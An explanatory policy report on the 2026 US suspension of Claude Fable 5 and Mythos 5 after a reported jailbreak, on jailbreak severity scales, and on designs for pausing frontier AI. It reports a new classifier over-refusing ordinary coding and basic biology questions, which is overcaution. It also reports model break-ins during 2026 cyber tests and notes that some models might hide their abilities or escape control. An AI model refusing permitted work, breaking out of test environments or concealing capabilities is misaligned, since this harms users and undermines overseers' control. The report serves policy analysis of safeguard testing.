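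An image filter is harder to check than a privacy notice, which a regulator can read. Someone has to try to defeat the filter, and a failed attempt rules out only the method tried. The US government faced a more difficult version of this problem in June 2026.

### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity.

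Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past these safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to senior officials, according to Axios reporting summarized by the law firm Steptoe.

On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older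 models stayed on sale.

According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model. The article discloses that its co-author Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board.

It isn't clear whether officials first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, says the department issued the directive when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request and calls the matter a misunderstanding.

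### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for particular exports. Such a letter can take effect at once, without public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited both a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

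Both were weak grounds for the license requirement. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which a buyer could copy and take away. A Fable 5 customer only sends questions to Anthropic's computers and gets answers back. As Mayer Brown pointed out, Commerce had taken the view in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the license requirement covered foreigners from every country.

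The department's export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Unlike the fund sponsors who heeded the SEC's requests, Anthropic had a formal order it could challenge, but it complied and negotiated. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. But the controls lasted only eighteen days, and even the 2010 drilling moratorium stood for more than three weeks before a judge blocked it. A government can impose a short pause on weak legal authority because the pause may end before a court rules.

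### The dispute over the evidence

On 12 June Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. By the end of the month it had reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, and it gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and had written code showing how to exploit one of them.

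Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the reported jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new, and the export controls denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese model already offered.

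Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had much to gain from the result. The comparisons also don't settle whether someone else could get past the same safeguards and obtain something worse, which may have worried officials more than what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. In a public description quoted by CNAS, the administration called the source of the jailbreak report a "highly credible trusted partner" but didn't indicate how serious the finding was.

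Testing before the release gives each side some support. Anthropic said that government testers in the US and Britain, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, more autonomous tasks within days. Fable 5 could be very hard to misuse broadly even if experts can get past its safeguards in particular cases.

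Opinion outside the administration was split, though not along party lines. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". A group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos wrote that the government had taken the best models away from defenders when no real risk justified it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the deemed-export controls "just absurd".

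Anthropic and CNAS agree that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A government that kept a model off the market until nobody could get past its safeguards would therefore ban it permanently. Governments need a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to matter, and in June 2026 neither the government nor the industry had agreed on one.

### How the models came back

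On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities, who could decide to restore access, and what "specific criteria" he would use to rescind the license requirement, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The legislators evidently didn't know of any condition Commerce had set for lifting the requirement.

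Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for a list of approved American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. It has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the jailbreak was irrelevant to a version whose users were supposed to have its cyber abilities. Its safety depends mainly on who uses it, and the government could vet a short list of organizations but not the public.

Lutnick wrote in his letter that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that the company had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He didn't elaborate on either point.

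Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. He cited the department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. (In export law, diversion means something reaching a user who isn't allowed to have it.) The word "now" implies that the risk had fallen since 12 June, presumably because of Anthropic's changes. Reuters also connected the decision to stronger safeguards, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

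The main change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist a different one.

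The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, which it calls a "safety margin". Widening the margin can disrupt many people's work because nearly all users are honest. In an invented example, people send 10 million coding requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Raising the share of honest requests blocked from 1% to 2% would block about 100,000 more of them each day to catch some of the 1,000 harmful ones. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model reduces the disruption but doesn't eliminate it.

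Anthropic didn't say how much the rate of wrongly blocked requests had risen. Days after the relaunch, some users complained that Fable 5 was refusing basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code. The company promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought that of the old safeguards too, the department had shut down a model whose protections its own testers considered very good. But this praise was reported by the company that benefits from it, and it isn't a measurement. The research group FAR.AI published better evidence on 29 July. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security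 Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Fable 5 and one OpenAI model had held up in its tests, while those of two rival models had not. FAR.AI ran these tests after the relaunch, so they can't show how much the new classifier contributed.

Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, with its own staff on hand to help test them.
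- It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for official research.
- It will work with the government and its competitors toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued nearly two years of joint testing. None of the promises has a deadline, and Anthropic didn't say how much computing power it would provide. If the promises helped end the pause, Commerce accepted commitments it would have trouble enforcing except by threatening to send another letter.

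The company also opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praised the channel as unusually open, since researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected developers what they found. But the channel doesn't pay for reports and excludes jailbreaks that concern chemical or biological weapons.

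### A scale for rating jailbreaks

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. So Amazon, whose report had set off the shutdown, was helping to write a standard for judging such reports. A more detailed draft followed within days. It has four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. It scores highest if the model does work at an expert's level, or greatly speeds up experts, and the consequences of misuse would be severe.
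- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It scores highest if the technique is already public and zero if, for example, a trusted researcher needed months to find it and has kept it secret.

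An assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that reveals one devastating flaw in widely used software might still get a modest total because it scores low on breadth and discoverability, so the draft lets the assessor raise the level but never lower it.

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, the assessor assigns it level 0 and stops there. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw, as SecurityBrief UK also explained.

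Anthropic's tests found that other models could do everything Fable 5 did, so the jailbreak that Amazon reported would seem to get level 0 as well. It is sensible to measure what attackers gain, and security specialists assess software flaws in much the same way, so this result doesn't mean Anthropic rigged the scale. But the choice of measure resembles that of Cuadrilla's consultants, who based their earthquake limit on damage to buildings. Anthropic's scale treats a bypass as unimportant until it yields something harmful, whereas an official might want to act on the first sign that the safeguards can fail.

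The scale also depends on which models other developers have released, so the developers with the weakest safeguards could set the baseline for everyone. If a careless developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, its abilities arguably become "widely available", and jailbreaks of better-protected models then score lower even though the jailbreaks haven't changed.

CNAS proposed four criteria on 26 June. Three are fairly close to Anthropic's. The other is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for a long conversation or a task the model carries out on its own. CNAS wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it, which would address the conflict of interest in letting a developer grade its own failures.

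In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published Version 1.0 of the industry framework and invited comments until 21 December 2026 (Kumari, *Explained*). The framework's factors match Anthropic's so closely that it very likely came from the same draft. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams already use for software flaws.

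| What the assessor looks at | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak unlocks | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How widely it works | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| Whether it works in long or autonomous tasks | – | Depth | – |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | – | Ease of deployment |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |

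The forum intends its scores to help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first. A government deciding when to pull a model or let it back also needs a rule that links each severity level to a response. Anthropic has suggested part of such a rule, under which it would immediately begin putting preliminary protections in place after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind. CNAS listed a wider range of responses, from fixing the jailbreak to verifying users' identities to cutting off public access, but didn't say which severity level should trigger each one.

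The companies went from announcement to Version 1.0 in four months, much faster than the eight years the battery-packaging committee took. No pause was in force at the time, though the memory of the last one and the prospect of another may have led them to work faster.

### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the Fable 5 directive, President Trump signed a gentler order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which the director of the NSA would designate a model a "covered frontier model". They also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. The framework would let a developer ask whether its model crossed the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other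 trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials.

A rejected draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days of access, but some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. The Fable 5 directive didn't formally contradict this, because Commerce relied on export law. But a developer that had read the order on 2 June as a promise that it wouldn't need a license learned on 12 June that it could still need one.

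OpenAI's next release more or less followed the voluntary route. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it had previewed its GPT-5.6 models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, according to Mayer Brown. It made the models generally available in July.

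*Fable's Return and Fallout* says the government mandated the preview, while OpenAI called it a request. The difference was probably small, because a competitor's best models were offline by government order. The executive order's framework wasn't due until August, so OpenAI complied before a formal procedure existed.

### Whether this was a pause on a product class

The Fable 5 episode had several features of a pause pending industry safeguards. The government temporarily took the product off the market, Anthropic developed a new safeguard, a government body tested it, and the product returned. The delay directly burdened Anthropic, the firm that could fix the problem, and it had a new classifier ready in under three weeks.

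But Commerce named two models from one company instead of defining a class, and other models that could do what Amazon had reported stayed on sale. That is closer to a recall, and Anthropic objected to it as "recalling a commercial model". A recall gives rivals no reason to improve their own safeguards, and they may gain customers while the product is off the market. FAR.AI's results suggest that some of those customers could have ended up with a less well-protected model.

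There was also no published condition for lifting the controls. The shared framework can't have been the condition, since it was still an early draft when the controls ended. Commerce accepted a fix for one jailbreak and a set of promises, after an evaluation that it described only in general terms. Another developer could learn from the episode that cooperation helps, but not how strong its safeguards have to be.

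Taken together with the GPT-5.6 preview, the episode looks a little more like a pause on a class of models. In late June the government was holding back the newest models of two leading developers because of the models' cyber abilities, one by order and one by request, but nobody had written down which other models belonged to that class.

Commerce could have defined which models needed a license, so that every developer knew whether its own was covered. Mayer Brown suggests that once the department has identified the technical features that worry it, it could list them in an existing temporary category in the export rules. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also notes that Commerce could in principle have classified the models under the standard export list.

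The NSA's threshold for covered models may eventually serve the same purpose, but it is set through a classified process. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model that stays just below the threshold. It also means a company may have to build a model, at great expense, and then ask the government whether the model exceeds it.

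## How a pause could work for new frontier AI capabilities

A government could avoid much of the uncertainty of the Fable 5 shutdown by specifying in advance which abilities trigger a pause and what ends it. Most parts of such a pause would be familiar from other industries. The main difference is that an AI developer can use a model inside the company, even to build the next model, without selling it.

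### An early design

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models, the most capable of their time, for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. The developers analyze the ability and put precautions in place.
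5. They resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Because every developer pauses, rivals can't win customers from one that is working on a fix, as they could during the Fable 5 shutdown. Alaga and Schuett considered several ways to hold developers to the scheme, including public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor and a law. They thought the scheme was promising but saw antitrust law as a serious obstacle, which a legal duty to pause would largely remove.

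In the autumn of 2026, American companies tried parts of the scheme separately. Six agreed to write safety standards without a pause in force, while OpenAI and Anthropic held back models under terms they set themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: each company monitors its models' abilities and behavior, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or testing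 method, though the companies promised to meet regularly and write standards.

Officials and the companies met on 3 December and set dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance.

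They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. An early auditor could help write better standards, but it could also end up checking a company against the company's existing practices. The January deadline still gives the companies only four months from the signing, which is quick for standards work, and customers keep the products in the meantime.

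This arrangement is weak because a company can miss every deadline and keep selling. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That deadline falls on about 1 February, a day after the standards are due. The force could assess the standards in its report, but nobody has said that it will.

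### Pauses that developers impose on themselves

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive published Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to a September essay that had called for slower progress. It describes several separate restraints, which some news reports ran together:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended.
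- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse.
- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company is also moving dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But smaller-scale research has continued, and it makes up for some of the lost time.

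In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. In October, five weeks before the essay presented the delay as a safety measure, Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

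Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence of whether investors thought the delay would cost the company much, because index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close.

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In July, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies had similarly written in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that competition pressured each company not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international tools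 for pacing the field.

A voluntary pause can show that waiting is possible, and Amodei hopes rivals will copy it. But the burden falls on the most cautious company. Both essays therefore call for shared rules, though only Amodei's discusses the government's role in enforcing them in much detail.

### What should set off a pause

Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, without matching improvements in safety and security. He would let a government agency set the exact levels. Altman and Brockman also propose a series of thresholds, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first would focus on whether people can monitor what the model is doing.

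To place the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*)·Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8. If it gives each one a probability of one-quarter, its perplexity is 4, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

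Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and developers can monitor it during training. It also tracks general ability, so nobody has to predict a specific danger in advance. But it depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into pieces. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that developers calculate it differently. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary text. Perplexity might therefore work better as a signal to run specific tests than as the trigger for a pause.

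Specific tests have the opposite fault, because they find only what someone thought to look for. At the 3 December meeting, officials and companies discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on the security of current encryption, and agreed that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A threshold based on the ability to break into computer networks could have missed an ability that bears on encryption.

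An incident would be a harder trigger to overlook. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that the companies disclosed between July and September 2026. Any of them could have triggered a pause. But the pause would start only after the harm had begun, and the rule would discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found three of its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and it might have been less willing to do that if finding one would take its products off the market. Google disclosed its May break-ins only in September, after a newspaper asked about them.

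The law can also name a type of product or release, which is easier to apply. In January 2026 the California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 867, a bill to stop the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for about four years while officials work out safety rules. A shop can tell whether a toy contains a chatbot. But the bill would not stop a child from using the same chatbot on a tablet, and a fixed period gives toymakers little reason to finish safeguards early. A similar rule for frontier models might cover every release of downloadable weights, even when the model is harmless.

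A capability threshold seems the best of these triggers for a cyber capability. Incidents would prompt new tests instead of an automatic pause, so developers would have less to lose from reporting them.

### Release, internal use and training

Once a model crosses the threshold, the mildest response is to stop its general release but allow staged access, in which a few approved users get it first. That lets software companies use a new cyber model to find and fix flaws. However, staged access may leave the developer with little reason to draft safeguards quickly.

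In the earlier example, a firm lost $15 million for each month of a pause, so it was willing to spend $60 million on a draft that ended the pause eight months sooner. Suppose the firm is an AI developer, and it uses the chips that would have served customers for its own research, where they are worth $9 million a month. The pause then costs it only $6 million a month. Ending the pause eight months sooner would save it $48 million, which is less than the $60 million cost of the draft.

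A release pause sets a developer back less if the developer gains something because the model isn't on sale, such as spare chips or rivals who can't study its answers. Internal use that would have happened anyway doesn't count. The gains from holding a model back may be growing. The research group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. But Amodei has said that holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June probably lost the company much of a several-month lead, which, if true, means a release pause still hurts the developer.

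The government can restore the incentive by pausing internal use as well. Amodei proposes that nobody use a significantly stronger new model to develop more capable ones for the first 60 to 90 days, with exceptions for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its own successor without human involvement, and he compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

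A fixed wait causes a proportionally larger delay if AI speeds up development. In a hypothetical case where a new generation takes six months, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by about half. If AI help cuts the cycle to two months, the same wait more than doubles it. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add about 8% to the slower cycle and 23% to the faster one. The real effects would be smaller than these figures because researchers could keep working with older models.

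Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers even the longer waits too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Enforcement is also difficult because a better method for training a model to follow instructions could count as either safety or capabilities research, and Anthropic currently decides which.

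A pause on training is the most restrictive option and the only one that reduces the danger of theft, because it prevents the model's weights from being created. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers blocking training or deployment to capping the computing power that companies use for research, because a blocked developer can move ahead by building better safeguards. A penalty default relies on the same reasoning. But before training starts, a regulator can only forecast what the model will be able to do, and a forecast is easier to challenge in court than a test result.

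### Who has the power

The European Union has the clearest existing power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

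The act also has a procedure similar to the arrangement in this report. Before ordering measures, the Commission can open a dialogue with the developer of a model that poses systemic risk. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The developer therefore writes the safeguards under threat of losing access to the market.

But the Commission negotiates with one developer at a time, and developers don't need its approval to sell a model. The power probably doesn't cover a model that an American company uses only for its own research. A developer could also respond to an order by leaving Europe out of a launch, which would do little to protect Europeans from attacks that come from elsewhere.

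The US government can use an export-control letter, as it did against Fable 5 on doubtful legal grounds, or the voluntary review created by the president's June order. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not let officials hold back a model.

Amodei wants Congress to require testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and to give these testers the power to block a release. Johnson reports that Amodei would let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. A state with its own power to pause models could act when the federal government did not, although developers might then have to meet several sets of conditions for lifting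 a pause.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a stricter measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Sanders argues that slowing down isn't enough, comparing it to easing off the gas instead of braking while racing toward a cliff. Amodei answers that a full halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely.

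The bill's condition for lifting the pause resembles Belgium's. Only the government could meet it, so a developer couldn't shorten the pause by drafting good safeguards. That is acceptable to someone who thinks no current safeguard would be good enough, but it removes most of the reason to involve the industry.

### Who drafts, and the charge of regulatory capture

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious body to draft the safeguards. Few people outside its member companies know as much about how frontier models fail. It has already published a scale for rating jailbreaks, and the companies have chosen it to coordinate their work under the accord.

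In 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a related argument about the November essay, saying that rules only companies with large legal teams can follow would let established firms write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complained that Amodei worried about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

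A capability threshold would spare start-ups with weaker models the cost of drafting safeguards. But a start-up would face that cost as soon as it built a model good enough to compete with the leaders. If a safety review cost $20 million, for example, a trillion-dollar company would hardly notice, while a new rival might need to raise more money.

If Amodei's waiting period made every developer wait 90 days after each new model, the leader would keep its place. But Anthropic's own version applies only to a model that advances the frontier. Under a law with the same limit, a follower that only matched the leader wouldn't have to wait and could close the gap. Whether the rule protects Anthropic therefore depends on how the law defines advancing the frontier, and nobody has written that definition yet.

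The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture for another reason. According to UA.News, he argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and are mostly wary of the industry.

Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, is suspicious of Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason to Sacks. He agreed with much of Amodei's essay but said the only federal bill the company had backed was an industry draft from October. He said the draft would have overridden some state laws and kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. UA.News reported that one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise the draft after it leaked.

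Sacks fears that Anthropic will write strict rules that hurt its rivals, and Bullock fears that it will write weak ones that leave it alone. The October draft gives Bullock's worry more support, though it is a single bill. A regulator can guard against both by deciding how much protection the safeguards must provide and asking the industry only how to achieve it. Smaller developers, customers and security researchers should also have seats on the drafting body.

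### Who tests, and whether a safety case would serve

Few outsiders can test a frontier model's safeguards. Anthropic has given employee-like access to evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment to such access but says the developers haven't given evaluators everything it implied, partly to protect their trade secrets. A regulator could require full access and penalize evaluators who leak what they see.

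Testing can also be dangerous. Several of the break-ins in 2026 occurred during cybersecurity tests, and Meta's happened after an outside testing company mistakenly left the model with internet access. Requiring more tests by more organizations would create more chances for such mistakes. The testers would need sealed networks, which someone would have to inspect before testing began.

A developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, distinguishes several arguments a developer might make, including that the model is unable to cause a disaster, that outside controls would stop it, and that it would behave well even if it had the chance to cause one. A developer can't argue inability for a model that has crossed a cyber threshold, so the safety case would have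 to rest mostly on controls, such as classifiers, monitoring and checks on users.

A safety case requires the developer to state each assumption, so a reviewer can look for weak ones. But the format also encourages people to collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case was careless and assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

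Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that any case-by-case approval can work. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become, so approval might just let companies continue with official endorsement. Their objection is most serious for models that might hide their abilities or escape control. For misuse by hackers, a reviewer can at least attack the safeguards and count how often the attacks succeed.

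A safety case would be useful only if the regulator hired people to try to break it. The regulator should also set a pass mark that allows for some successful jailbreaks. As *AI #173* argued during the Fable 5 shutdown, a model that is good at writing secure code also has the knowledge needed to attack code.

### How long a pause can protect anyone

The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. After that, an attacker may be able to use an open-weight model instead of the paused one. Amodei estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months at most, which suggests a little more time before attackers have an alternative. The two estimates measure different gaps, and the lag for a single ability, such as finding software flaws, could be shorter or longer than either.

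A release pause might lengthen the lag, because followers learn from a leading model's answers and couldn't do so until its release. But part of the protected period may have passed before the pause starts if the developer has spent months training and testing the model while others worked on theirs.

The pause is still useful if defenders use the time. In an invented example, a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and approved defenders with early access fix 10 a day. After 90 days, only 100 remain. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears on day 60, attackers can use it to find the 400 that remain. Without the pause, they could have found all 1,000 on the first day. Doubling the speed of repairs would help more than adding a month to the pause, so the regulator should spend as much effort on repairs as on reviewing the draft.

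### A worked design for a new cyber capability

Suppose Congress wants to prepare for models that can take over a well-defended company network without human help. It might pass a law that sets up the following pause. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | With its safeguards off, a model takes over a test network in at least 20 of 100 attempts |
| Product class | Every model that meets the trigger, whoever made it |
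| What stops | General release, and use of the model to develop more capable ones |
| What continues | Safety research, testing, and staged access for approved defenders |
| Power | CAISI orders the pause with written reasons, and a court rules on any challenge within 30 days |
| Draft | An industry committee delivers it by day 45, when CAISI also publishes a fallback text |
| Test | Two outside teams attack each developer's safeguards for 1,000 hours each, by day 75 |
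| Lifting condition | No technique the teams find lets the model complete more than 2 of 100 test attacks |
| Expiry | Day 90, with one possible renewal of 60 days, after which the fallback text becomes binding |

A pause is triggered more reliably when the test includes enough attempts. If the trigger is 3 successes in 10 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30% would not trigger the pause in more than a third of tests. With a trigger of 20 successes in 100 attempts, that would happen only about 1% of the time.

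Each developer could return to the market as soon as its own safeguards passed, so a slow rival couldn't delay it. The ban on using the model for capabilities research would keep pressure on developers to avoid delay. CAISI's fallback text should be strict enough that developers would rather write their own.

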